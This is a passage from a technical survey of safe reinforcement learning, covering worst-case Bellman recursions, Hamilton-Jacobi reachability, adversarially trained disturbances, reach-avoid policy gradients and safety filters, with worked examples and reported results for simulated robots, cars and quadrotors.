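The largest number in a list doesn't depend on how we group the numbers. The largest of 6, 12 and 0 is 12, whether we compare all three at once or first pick the larger of 12 and 0. Applying the equation step by step therefore gives the largest single-step cost on any trajectory that can occur from $s$.

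In the earlier example, a first cost of 6 precedes a choice between option A (12 or 0) and option B (9 or 7). The new recursion gives 12 for A and 9 for B, so the agent picks B. This choice no longer depends on past costs, because if the worst cost so far is $m$, the scores are $\max\{m, 12\}$ for A and $\max\{m, 9\}$ for B, and B is never worse.

When the agent also chooses its actions, the equation for margins is

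$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a \min_{s'} V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the robot that approaches a corner with a possibly wet floor, the margin of −1 now passes back unchanged through the open stretch, so the approach gets a value of −1 instead of 0.5. Discounting works as in the safety Bellman equation, and it still hides distant failures. The update is still a contraction, because taking the worst next state can't widen the gap between two estimates.

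### Learning from the worst outcome so far

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a form of Q-learning for the worst case. Heger kept the discounted sum of costs and changed only the treatment of luck, so the agent minimises the largest total that can occur. After a step with cost $c$, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{Q(s,a),\ c + \gamma \min_b Q(s',b)\Big\}.$$

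The estimates have to start too low, and they can only rise. Suppose an action ends the run with a cost of 12 or 0, equally likely, and its estimate starts at 0. The estimate stays at 0 until the agent first sees a 12, then rises to 12 and stays there. Ordinary Q-learning would settle at the average, 6. The worst-case update needs no learning rate because it doesn't average.

The same idea works for the worst step. The agent starts with every estimate at the highest possible margin and lowers it with

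$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big\{Q(s,a),\ g(s),\ \max_b Q(s',b)\Big\}.$$

With finitely many states and actions, this finds the correct values even without a discount, as long as the agent keeps trying every action and every possible outcome keeps occurring. The estimates never fall below the correct values, because each update uses numbers that are at least as high as the correct ones. Once the estimates stop falling, none exceeds the current margin or the best estimate in any possible next state. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate then never reaches a state whose margin is below its starting estimate, so the estimates aren't too high either.

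However, the one-way rule can't correct an estimate that is too low. If a faulty sensor registers a crash once, the estimate stays low permanently. A neural network causes a similar problem, because an update for one state can lower the estimates for others.

### A general theory of convergence

Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, put Heger's method, ordinary Q-learning and two-player games into one framework. Their generalised Markov decision process has the Bellman equation

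$$V(s) = \bigotimes_a\Big(R(s,a) + \gamma \bigoplus_{s'} V(s')\Big).$$

The symbol $\bigotimes$ stands for any rule that summarises values over actions, and $\bigoplus$ for any rule that summarises values over next states.

| Problem | Summary over actions | Summary over next states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | maximum | average |
| Game with alternating moves | maximum or minimum, depending on whose turn it is | average |
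| Heger's worst case, with rewards | maximum | minimum over possible states |

The equation has exactly one solution if $\gamma$ is below 1 and neither summary increases the largest difference between two sets of values. Maxima, minima, medians and averages with fixed weights all meet the second condition. The mode doesn't, because a tiny change in the values can change which one is most common.

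Their main theorem covers learning in which the agent updates one state at a time from noisy experience. It splits each update into the weight on the old estimate, $G$, and the influence of the other estimates, $F$. The estimates converge if repeated updates eventually erase the old estimate's influence, $F \le \gamma(1-G)$, and the updates recover the correct values when the agent already uses the correct values for the next states. For Q-learning with learning rate $\eta$, $G = 1-\eta$. The new information has weight $\eta$, which the discount reduces to $F = \gamma\eta$, so the inequality holds.

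The theorem doesn't require the sum in the framework's equation, so it can also cover a discounted min/max recursion whose updates meet the theorem's conditions.

Littman and Szepesvári also point out a problem for worst-case agents that estimate transition probabilities. Such an agent must learn exactly which next states are possible, whereas a small error in a probability does little harm when the objective is an average. A common way to smooth estimates adds one to every count, which gives every next state a positive probability. A worst-case agent would then plan as if any action could lead straight to the worst state in the model. Littman and Szepesvári suggest assigning zero probability to any transition the agent has never observed.

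### Too cautious and not cautious enough

That suggestion leaves the agent unaware of dangers it hasn't met. If an outcome has a probability of one in a million, the chance of missing it in a million tries is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.37.$$

The million tries have to be of the same action in the same state. The estimate is the same as if the outcome were impossible until it first occurs, and the same as if it were certain from then on.

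The worst case also gives no guidance if the noise has no upper limit. As with the pendulum, a large enough push is possible at every step, so all policies look equally bad. Even with limited noise, the agent may give up a useful route to avoid a very unlikely accident. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Mihatsch and Neuneier, 2002) calls the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive".

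### An opponent with limited strength

Control theory has long used a compromise. Engineers write the next state as $s' = f(s,a,d)$, where the disturbance $d$ might be a gust of wind or a change in tyre grip. They then choose a bounded set $D$ and require the controller to cope with every disturbance in it. The equation becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_a \min_{d\in D} V\big(f(s,a,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

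The bound replaces the probabilities, so the guarantee depends heavily on where it is set. Suppose a normally distributed disturbance acts independently 50 times a second. It would exceed four standard deviations about once every five minutes, five about once every ten hours, and six about once every four months. A wider bound gives a longer-lasting guarantee but leaves fewer states that count as safe. The guarantee no longer holds once a disturbance exceeds the bound, although the system may not fail.

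In continuous time, this is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs game, named partly after Rufus Isaacs, who developed the theory of pursuit games. Up to a final time $T$, its value satisfies

$$0 = \min\Big\{g(s) - V(s,t),\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_{d\in D} \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,d)\Big\}, \qquad V(s,T) = g(s).$$

Here $f$ gives the rate of change of the state. At each point, one of the two terms is zero. If the worst margin is the current one, $V$ equals $g$. If it is still to come, $V$ stays constant along the motion as long as both players play their best.

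### Who moves first

The order of moves can decide whether a state counts as safe. Suppose a car must swerve left or right around a cyclist, who also moves left or right. The margin is −1 if they choose the same side and 1 otherwise. The worst-case margin is −1 if the cyclist moves after seeing the car's choice, but 1 if the car moves after seeing the cyclist's.

In the Isaacs game, the disturbance may react to the controller's current action but not to its future ones. This is the cautious choice, because it gives the opponent an advantage that real wind doesn't have. The advantage makes no difference in continuous time if the control and the disturbance affect the motion separately, as when an engine's thrust and the force of the wind add together.

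If neither player sees the other's choice, the best policy may be random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable one. Littman and Szepesvári's theory covers such games for sums of rewards. If the car chooses by coin toss, its average margin is 0, but it still hits the cyclist half the time. Evaluating a random policy this way therefore brings back the averaging that treating chance as an opponent was meant to avoid.

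### Training the opponent

Grid methods can solve the game only for systems with few state variables. ISAACS, a 2023 method by Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, instead trains two neural networks against each other in simulation, one choosing the robot's actions and the other choosing the disturbances. A critic learns the safety value $Q(s,a,d)$ of each combination of state, action and disturbance. The controller's network is trained to raise this value, and the opponent's network is trained to lower it.

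If the action and the disturbance determine the next state, the critic can learn from a single observed step without averaging error. An exact solution guards against the worst disturbance in $D$, but a network trained as the opponent may not find that disturbance. In Hsu and colleagues' earlier two-car game, the learned defender was similarly too weak, which made the attacker's policy look better than it was.

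### Avoiding collisions on slippery roads

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, apply the idea to a car that has to swerve around a sudden obstacle on a slippery road. Such a car can fail in two ways, by hitting the obstacle or by swerving so hard that it spins. They combine a margin for each danger into one number. In the sign convention used here, it is

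$$g = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\Big(e^{-\kappa g_{\text{collision}}} + e^{-\kappa g_{\text{stability}}}\Big).$$

This is a smooth approximation of the smaller margin, and it gets closer as $\kappa$ grows. It is cautious because it underestimates the smaller margin, by at most $\ln 2/\kappa$. For example, if both margins are 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 10, the combined margin is 0.43.

Jiang and colleagues learn a reachability value from recordings of real cars driven at their limits. The value shows whether the car can stay safe over a limited time horizon, and it becomes the cost in a constrained Markov decision process. A feedback rule adjusts the multiplier on this cost while the driving policy trains. In simulation and with a real vehicle, the policy reached its goal more often, steered more smoothly and kept larger margins than the methods it was compared with.

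These results support using a forward-looking margin, but they don't show that the policy is safe under the worst disturbance. A constrained Markov decision process limits an expected cost, so the final policy again depends on an average. The recordings also contain only the disturbances that occurred that day.

The order of moves is easy to confuse, as the definitions by Jiang and colleagues show. They call a state unsafe if some disturbance defeats every control, and safe otherwise. A state is therefore safe if each disturbance has some control that works against it. But their formula for the safe states sets a stronger condition, that one control works against every disturbance. In the cyclist example, the car is safe under the weaker condition and unsafe under the stronger one. The Isaacs game lies between the two, because the controller can react to what has happened so far but can't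 foresee the disturbance.

### Combining a task with an opponent

An agent that only guards against an opponent has no task. The usual solution is a safety filter, which overrides a separately trained task policy near danger. Rao and colleagues instead learn a single policy for both, using two critics. The safety critic $Y$ estimates the worst margin under the current policy:

$$Y(s,a,d) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[Y(s',a',d')\big]\Big\}.$$

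Here $a'$ and $d'$ are the choices that the current policy and its opponent make in the next state. The joint critic $Q$ estimates the return, but the safety critic caps it:

$$Q(s,a,d) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,\, g(s)\} + \gamma\min\Big\{r + \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}\min_{d'} Q(s',a',d')\big],\ Y(s,a,d)\Big\}.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reward is 1, the current margin is 50, and the reward plus the expected future value is 10. If $Y$ is 50, the cap has no effect, and the joint value is $0.1 + 9 = 9.1$, the ordinary return. If $Y$ is −50, the joint value is −44.9. Rewards are never negative, so a safe alternative always looks better and the agent avoids the action.

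A safe action with a narrow margin causes a problem. If $Y$ is 5, the joint value is only 4.6, and the agent may prefer a less rewarding action with more room. Rao and colleagues therefore multiply all margins by a large number $K$, which leaves their signs unchanged but raises the cap. If rewards are at most $R$ and the safety value, before scaling, never falls below $\delta$ for the safe policies in question, the cap has no effect on them once

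$$K \ge \frac{(2-\gamma)R}{(1-\gamma)\,\delta}.$$

With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, $K$ must be at least 10,100. If the best policy runs along the safety boundary, $\delta$ is 0 and no finite $K$ is enough. The loss in return then shrinks as $K$ grows, if staying a tiny distance from the boundary reduces the return only slightly.

### Learning at two speeds

The safety critic evaluates the policy, the policy comes from the joint critic, and the joint critic uses the safety critic as its cap. Each critic's update is a contraction if the other critic stays fixed, but the combined update may not be, because a tiny change in $Q$ can change which action is best and therefore the whole safety evaluation.

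Rao and colleagues solve this by letting the safety critic learn much faster than the joint critic. For example, if the safety critic's learning rate after $n$ updates is $n^{-0.6}$ and the joint critic's is $n^{-1}$, the joint critic's rate is a hundredth of the safety critic's after 100,000 updates. The safety critic can then settle before the policy changes much.

The joint critic provably converges to the highest return that a policy can earn without ever leaving the safe set. The proof applies to tables of values and requires $\delta > 0$ and a large enough $K$. It also assumes that the critic's estimates end up close to estimates that rank safe actions above unsafe ones. From there, the remaining error shrinks exponentially. The theorem doesn't show that learning gets this close from an arbitrary start, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent is safe during training.

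The theorem's guarantee also depends on the safety critic giving a negative value to every action that could lead out of the safe set under at least one disturbance. Discounting can break this assumption, because an action that makes failure certain 20 steps later can still have a positive value. Chance can break it too. Suppose the current margin is 1, and an action leads to permanent safety with a margin of 1 with probability 0.99 and to permanent failure with a margin of −1 with probability 0.01. At $\gamma = 0.9$, its safety value is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.98 = 0.98$. Because this value is positive, the guarantee that the policy stays safe with probability one doesn't apply. If the designer let the opponent choose the outcome, the value would be −0.8.

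### A gap in the treatment of randomness

The proof also assumes that the agent's training targets are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the right-hand sides of the two equations. Both equations average over next states before taking a minimum. An agent that observes only one next state per update has to take the minimum first, and averaging the results over many updates gives a different number.

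In the earlier example with a current margin of 0.5 and a next value of 2 or −1, the minimum in the safety equation should be 0.5, but the sampled minimums average −0.25. Smaller learning rates don't remove this error. Averaging two independent next states before taking the minimum gives 0.125, which is closer but still too low.

The appendices restate the assumption, and the convergence proof then treats the difference between the sampled and correct targets as noise that averages to zero. They don't show how to obtain a target whose error averages to zero from one sampled next state.

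The assumption holds if the action and the disturbance together determine the next state, or if the agent knows the transition probabilities and computes the average itself. Otherwise, the safety critic learns the version with the average outside the minimum. This version never gives a higher value, so the error makes the agent more cautious. One could instead define both equations with the average outside the minimum. A single sample would then give an unbiased estimate, and the contraction proofs would still work, but the rest of the theory would need checking.

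### What the experiments found

Rao and colleagues first tested the method on a point that moves along a line and must stay between −1 and 1. The reward was highest at 1.2, just outside the safe region. The problem had 60,379 states, 9 actions and no randomness, so they could compute every value exactly. They compared the joint policy with three filters that combine separate task and safety critics. None of the policies left the safe region.

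| Policy | Average return lost, compared with the best safe policy |
|---|---|
| Best-ranked safe action | 0.30 |
| Safe action closest to the task policy's choice | 0.30 |
| Standard safety filter | 0.45 |
| Joint policy, $K$ = 1,000 | 5.61 |
| Joint policy, $K$ = 10,000 | 0.54 |
| Joint policy, $K$ = 20,000 | 0 |

The first filter loses return because its task critic ranks actions as if the agent could later cross the boundary. The joint policy avoids this mistake, but it beats the three filters only with a very large $K$.

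For larger problems, they built JointSAC, which follows ISAACS and uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that encourages varied actions. They tested it on 11 simulated tasks in which an opponent pushed the robot's body, with 1,500 test runs per task. They compared it with methods including a safety filter and two, based on PPO and SAC, that put a multiplier on expected cost. The table gives the average return and then the average number of steps with a violation.

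| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with multiplier | SAC with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267; 0.03 | 1,170; 0.00 | 1,074; 0.97 | 755; 0.40 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,870; 0.00 | 973; 0.00 | 3,963; 0.25 | 701; 0.27 |
| Half-cheetah with a speed limit | 2,238; 0.00 | 1,152; 0.00 | 2,296; 0.36 | 1,687; 0.47 |
| Four-legged ant with a speed limit | 941; 0.00 | 674; 0.05 | 113; 0.89 | 1,252; 0.12 |

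JointSAC got more reward than the safety filter on ten of the 11 tasks and almost the same on the other, balancing a pole. Its highest violation rate was 0.03, on the hopper, where a fall ends the run, so it fell in about 3% of runs. That is good for a learned policy, but far from the theorem's probability of zero.

The networks also depart from the theory because the joint critic learned at half the speed of the safety critic throughout, whereas the proof needs the ratio of their speeds to fall towards zero. The researchers set $K$ between 200 and 1,200, choosing for each task the largest value that caused no violations or unstable training. Higher values generally increased the return but made training unstable on the walker. The pushes came from trained opponents, so a stronger opponent might still cause failures that these tests missed.

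## How do policy-gradient methods train on the worst step?

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy's parameters directly, using the worst cost of each complete run. Unlike Q-learning, it does not need a Bellman equation, and no exact one exists for the expected worst step on the original states. Its estimates of which direction to adjust the parameters are correct on average, even in a random environment, but they are noisy, so most practical algorithms add a critic. If the critic uses the min/max recursion, it reintroduces the recursion's error.

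### The gradient of a complete run

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and $M(\tau)$ for the largest cost on the trajectory $\tau$. The expected worst cost is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,M(\tau)$. The gradient of $\ln p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau M(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[M(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

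The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum, in which only the policy's terms depend on $\theta$. The others have a gradient of zero, which leaves

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[M(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The agent can estimate this without knowing the transition probabilities. It completes some runs, records the largest cost in each, and averages the bracketed expression over the runs. It takes each maximum after the run ends, so it never compares a cost with an average of later costs.

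In the earlier example, the agent incurs a cost of 6, then chooses between option A (a cost of 12 or 0) and option B (a cost of 9 or 7). Suppose the policy picks A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and $p$ is now 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability of the agent's choice with respect to $\theta$ is 0.5 if it picks A and −0.5 if it picks B. The four outcomes are equally likely.

| Outcome | Worst cost | Gradient estimate | Estimate after subtracting 6 |
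|---|---|---|---|
| A, then 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| A, then 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, then 9 | 9 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| B, then 7 | 7 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Average | 8.5 | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The expected worst cost is $9p + 8(1-p)$, and its true derivative with respect to $\theta$ is also 0.25. Because the derivative is positive, the agent correctly lowers $\theta$ and picks B more often.

### Less noise with the running maximum

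The estimates in the third column have a standard deviation of 4.4, about 18 times the gradient. The agent would have to average 309 runs just to make the typical error as small as the gradient.

Subtracting a baseline from $M$ reduces the noise. Any number $b$ that is fixed before the agent chooses its action leaves the average unchanged, because action probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big] = b\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

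The running maximum $m_t$, the largest cost before step $t$, is such a number. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (M - m_t)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The weight $M - m_t$ is how much the worst cost so far rises from step $t$ onwards. On a run with costs of 1, 0, 4 and 2, the four actions get weights of 4, 3, 3 and 0. The last weight is 0 because the worst step has already passed.

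In the example, subtracting 6 cuts the standard deviation to 1.7 and the number of runs to 45. Subtracting the expected worst cost, 8.5, cuts them to 1.1 and 20. This expectation isn't known in advance, but a critic can learn to predict it from the state and the running maximum. If the critic's predictions are wrong, the gradient estimates are noisier but still right on average.

Long runs and rare failures still make the gradient hard to estimate. The gradients of the log-probabilities at different steps are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. And if only one run in a thousand has a nonzero worst cost, the other 999 each give a gradient estimate of zero before a baseline is subtracted.

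### What a policy without memory can't express

An unbiased gradient can improve a policy only within the set of policies that its parameters can represent. In the earlier case where the worst cost so far is equally likely to be 2 or 6, every policy that depends only on the current state has an expected worst cost of 8. The true gradient for these policies is therefore zero everywhere, and the updates are only noise.

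With the running maximum as an extra input, the policy can learn to choose differently in the two cases, which lowers the cost to 7.5. Using it only as a baseline doesn't allow this, because a baseline changes the size of the updates but not the policy's input. Even with the extra input, gradient steps may stop at a local optimum.

### Limiting the expected worst cost

*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the running maximum in both ways. It maximizes return over policies whose expected worst cost stays within a limit $b$. The policy and the critics take the augmented state as input, and the cost critics predict the sum of future increases in the running maximum. Because this is a sum, their Bellman equation is exact even in a random environment.

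To see how an update can respect the limit, let $A(s,m,a)$ be the advantage of an action for cost, meaning the later increases expected after that action minus those expected from the current policy. If $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi'$ a candidate to replace it, then over runs of fixed length

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,m_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent has data from $\pi$ but not from $\pi'$, so it averages over the states that $\pi$ visits. This introduces an error, which the agent keeps small by restricting how much the policy can change in one update. If the estimate plus a bound on this error is at most $b$, the new policy meets the limit. With exact advantages, this guarantee holds at every update throughout training.

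In simulated robot locomotion, the method significantly outperformed existing ones. But its guarantee is for the average over runs, so a policy with rare, severe failures can still satisfy it, as with a budget on total cost. The follow-up, *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, seeks a high-probability bound instead. It also handles several kinds of cost by tracking a separate running maximum for each, so every new constraint adds a variable to the state. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) applies the same construction to changes in a safety index, a function designed to rise as the agent approaches danger.

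### When the critic replaces the run

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) together with a critic, and often uses the critic's estimate in place of the outcome of a complete run. This lets it learn from short stretches of experience, with much less noise. Unlike errors in a baseline, errors in this estimate bias the gradient.

For the choice between A and B, the min/max recursion gives values of 6 and 8 at the second step. At $p = 0.5$, the gradient computed from these values is $p(1-p)(6-8) = -0.5$ instead of 0.25. Because the sign is wrong, training makes the worse option more likely. More data won't correct this error.

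PPO and SAC, the algorithms behind most of these methods, choose actions at random during training, which causes a similar error even in a deterministic environment. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of such a policy by averaging the recursion over its actions, and derive a policy gradient for this value. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, extend the definition to reach-avoid problems:

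$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min\big\{g(s),\ \max\{l(s),\,V^\pi(s')\}\big\}\Big].$$

In a pure avoidance task, the delivery robot from the discussion of wet floors approaches a corner with a margin of 0.5, then crosses an open stretch with a margin of 3. This time the floor is always dry, but the policy is random. With probability $p$ the robot then follows a safe path with a margin of 2, and otherwise it hits the wall, with a margin of −1. The recursion gives the open stretch a value of $3p-1$ and the approach a value of $\min\{0.5,\ 3p-1\}$. The approach's value reaches its maximum at $p = 0.5$, when the robot still crashes in half of its runs. The true expected worst margin is $1.5p-1$, which keeps rising until $p$ is 1.

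Sharpless and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the discounted version of this value never exceeds the best value any policy can achieve, and that some policy attains it. They therefore call the estimates conservative. But an estimate can be below the best policy's value and still be far too high for the policy that is running. At $p = 0.6$, the recursion gives the approach a value of 0.5, but the true expectation is −0.1 and the robot crashes in 40% of runs.

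In practice the algorithms can avoid getting stuck there. The exact gradient of the approach's value would give no weight to the open stretch once $p$ exceeds 0.5, because the stretch no longer affects that value. Because So and colleagues found the required weighting of states hard to simulate, they use the states that the policy ordinarily visits. Those states include the open stretch, where the good line still has a higher value than the bad one, so $p$ continues to rise. After training, they also replace the random policy with its most likely action, which removes this source of error in a deterministic environment.

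### A multiplier for each state

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the recursion as a constraint on an ordinary task. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from $s$ and $V_g^\pi(s)$ the worst margin on the way. Among starting states in the safe set, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\big[V^\pi(s)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g^\pi(s)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every such } s.$$

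From starting states outside the safe set, where failure is unavoidable, the agent only tries to make the worst margin as high as possible.

A single multiplier on the average margin would let a margin of 1 from one starting state make up for −1 from another. Yu and colleagues instead train a network that gives each state its own multiplier $\lambda(s)\ge 0$. The policy maximises, and the multipliers minimise,

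$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p_0}\big[V^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,V_g^\pi(s)\big].$$

A state's multiplier rises when the worst margin from that state is negative, such as −0.2, and falls towards zero when the margin is positive. Where no policy can meet the constraint, the multiplier grows without limit, as *Feasible Actor-Critic* had shown for multipliers on each state's expected cost. Yu and colleagues therefore cap it. With a high cap, the margin outweighs the return in those states, so the agent doesn't need to know the safe set beforehand.

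The critic for the worst margin uses the safety Bellman equation with the current policy's action. As in RESPO, the critics learn fastest, followed by the policy and then the multipliers, and the policy provably converges to a local optimum. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, a deterministic policy, and finitely many states and actions. However, the policy update differentiates with respect to the action, which requires continuous actions. The larger experiments also use versions built on SAC and PPO, whose policies are stochastic.

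For a moving point with limited acceleration, the learned safe set closely matched a numerical solution. In another test, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle that lay partly outside its permitted altitude range of 0.5 to 1.5. Over five training runs, the method learned to track the permitted part accurately without violations. Methods that penalised total cost achieved higher returns, but the quadrotor left the permitted range. Another method used a control barrier function, a hand-designed measure of how fast the system may approach a boundary. It kept the quadrotor safe by flying it horizontally, but tracked the circle poorly.

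In navigation tasks with 76 or 112 observed variables, the method had the fewest violations and similar or better returns. It had more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the safe set. Ganai (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, found another weakness by starting the accelerating point in acceptable states from which it could not avoid a failure. An agent trained with RESPO returned to the safe set, but one trained with Yu and colleagues' method, which penalises only the worst violation, did not.

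### Reaching a target at the lowest total cost

RC-PPO, a method by So and colleagues, searches for the lowest-cost policy that reaches a target without failing. Maximizing a weighted sum of reward and cost can miss this policy. In their example, an agent that starts at A can reach one target for a reward of 10 at a cost of 10, or another for a reward of 20 at a cost of 20. From B it can reach a target for a reward of 20 at a cost of 30, or give up, with no reward and no cost. The best policy takes the lower-cost target from A and reaches the target from B. If the agent maximizes reward minus $w$ times cost, it takes the lower-cost target from A only when $w > 1$ and tries to reach the target from B only when $w < 2/3$, so no single weight produces the best policy.

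The example depends on the unequal rewards. With a reward of 40 for every target and $w = 1$, the agent chooses correctly from both states. Stronger evidence comes from a grid search in which So and colleagues trained PPO with many combinations of target reward, penalty and cost weight. RC-PPO achieved a better trade-off between success and cost than PPO did with any of them.

RC-PPO gives the agent a budget $z$ at the start and subtracts each cost from it. The state also contains a flag $y$, which is −1 until the first failure and 1 from then on. In the convention used here, the target margin on these extended states is

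$$\hat l(s,y,z) = \min\{\,l(s),\ -Cy,\ z\,\},$$

for some positive constant $C$. It is at least 0 exactly when the agent is in the target, has never failed and has not overspent. The value of a starting state is the highest $\hat l$ on the trajectory, and the lowest total cost is the smallest starting budget with a value of at least 0. Optimisation theory calls this rewriting, which turns the objective into a bound that one then minimises, the epigraph form.

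Training has two phases. In the first, a PPO-style algorithm trains a policy on randomly chosen budgets, with the discounted recursion as its critic. In the second, So and colleagues make the policy deterministic, retrain the critic on it, and search for the smallest sufficient budget by repeatedly halving the range of candidates. Ten halvings narrow a range of 1,000 to about 1.

On simulated tasks, RC-PPO's total cost was up to 57% lower than that of existing methods with similar success rates. With a weak motor, RC-PPO learned to swing a pendulum back and forth to build up energy before raising it. It also learned to fly a quadrotor downwind at first instead of against the wind.

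The theory requires deterministic dynamics, but So and colleagues also tested the pendulum with random noise added to the controls. All three methods reached the target in every run, and the table below gives their additional cost.

| Method | No noise | Small noise | Large noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC-PPO | 35.3 | 41.4 | 132.9 |
| RESPO | 92.0 | 93.6 | 179.2 |
| PPO with a small cost penalty | 97.7 | 98.6 | 150.2 |

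RC-PPO still had the lowest cost, but its lead over the next-best method shrank from 62% to 12%. The pendulum task has no failure set, so these results are weak evidence about safety under noise. When the target is unreachable, RC-PPO can also assign the same value to a policy that fails dangerously and one that merely doesn't reach the target.

### Two objectives at once

A reach-avoid agent has no reason to stay safe after it arrives. Sharpless and colleagues correct this by scoring the whole trajectory:

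$$\min\Big\{\max_t l(s_t),\ \min_t g(s_t)\Big\}.$$

They prove that in a deterministic environment this problem splits into two familiar ones. The agent first learns the best worst margin it can keep from each state, $V_A(s)$. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with the new target margin

$$\tilde l(s) = \min\{\,l(s),\ V_A(s)\,\}.$$

Suppose a drone enters its landing zone with a target margin of 1 but is moving too fast to avoid a crash, so $V_A$ is −0.5. The new margin is also −0.5, so the arrival doesn't count.

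A second theorem covers an agent that must visit two targets in either order. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the best target margins it can still reach for each. The new margin is

$$\tilde l(s) = \max\big\{\min\{l_1(s),V_2(s)\},\ \min\{l_2(s),V_1(s)\}\big\},$$

so arriving at one target counts only if the agent can go on to the other.

These problems need memory even without randomness. If an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a target at each end, a deterministic rule based only on its position always sends it the same way from the middle, so it can't reach both targets. Sharpless and colleagues prove that once the agent remembers the best or worst value so far of each objective, no other information about the past can improve the result.

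The DOHJ-PPO algorithm trains the combined policy alongside the critics for the separate problems. It starts the rollouts for the separate problems from states that the combined policy visits. Without this step, it did no better than standard methods, because the avoidance critic might learn only about regions far from the target.

In tests with a hopper, a fighter jet, a navigating robot and the half-cheetah, DOHJ-PPO came first or second on every task among more than ten methods, across 1,000 runs each. Most other methods often achieved one objective but seldom both. Sharpless and colleagues then added random noise to the half-cheetah's velocities, with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. When the task was to reach a target and stay safe, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was 8% to 22% above the second-best method's with noise up to 1, but all methods did equally badly with noise of 2. When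 the task was to reach two targets, its lead was over 30% in all but one setting, where it was over 15%.

These are the best results from three training runs, not averages. They measure success directly, so they show that the policy can tolerate some noise, but they don't show that its critic is accurate. Sharpless and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for random dynamics need more work.

### Learning safety first

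Yu and colleagues' method and Rao and colleagues' joint operator both train one policy for task and safety together. The alternative is to learn safety first and use it in a safety filter, which can serve many tasks and keeps checking the policy after training.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI), answers a common objection to filtering by proving that it need not reduce performance. The agent maximises its expected discounted return under the constraint that its probability of ever failing is exactly zero. An action is safe if every next state it could lead to is in the safe set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

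Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment during training. Their separation theorem guarantees that the agent never fails, even while learning. It also guarantees that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with bounded rewards converges on the filtered problem. Finally, under the theorem, if a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

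Which safe action the filter substitutes doesn't affect the best achievable return. The filtered actions are safe whatever the task policy proposes, so the agent's return can't exceed that of the best safe policy. The agent can achieve that return because the filter leaves the best safe policy's actions unchanged.

The theorem's most important assumption is that a perfect filter exists. It also assumes that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. It allows random transitions and averages the return over them, but safety must hold for every possible outcome, so the theorem may not apply if the noise is unbounded.

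Whether the filter is active during training also matters. Suppose a robot can reach its destination by a short path along a ledge or by a longer road. A task policy trained without the filter heads for the ledge, where the filter may repeatedly turn it back. A policy trained with the filter learns that the filter blocks the ledge, so it takes the road. The filters that reduced return in Rao and colleagues' test used task values learned without a filter, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

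### Evidence for the separation theorem

Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or a wall, and in the other it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. One filter relied on the critic's estimate of the worst margin. The other simulated each proposed action, as Hsu and colleagues' filter did, and accepted it only if the car could then stop safely.

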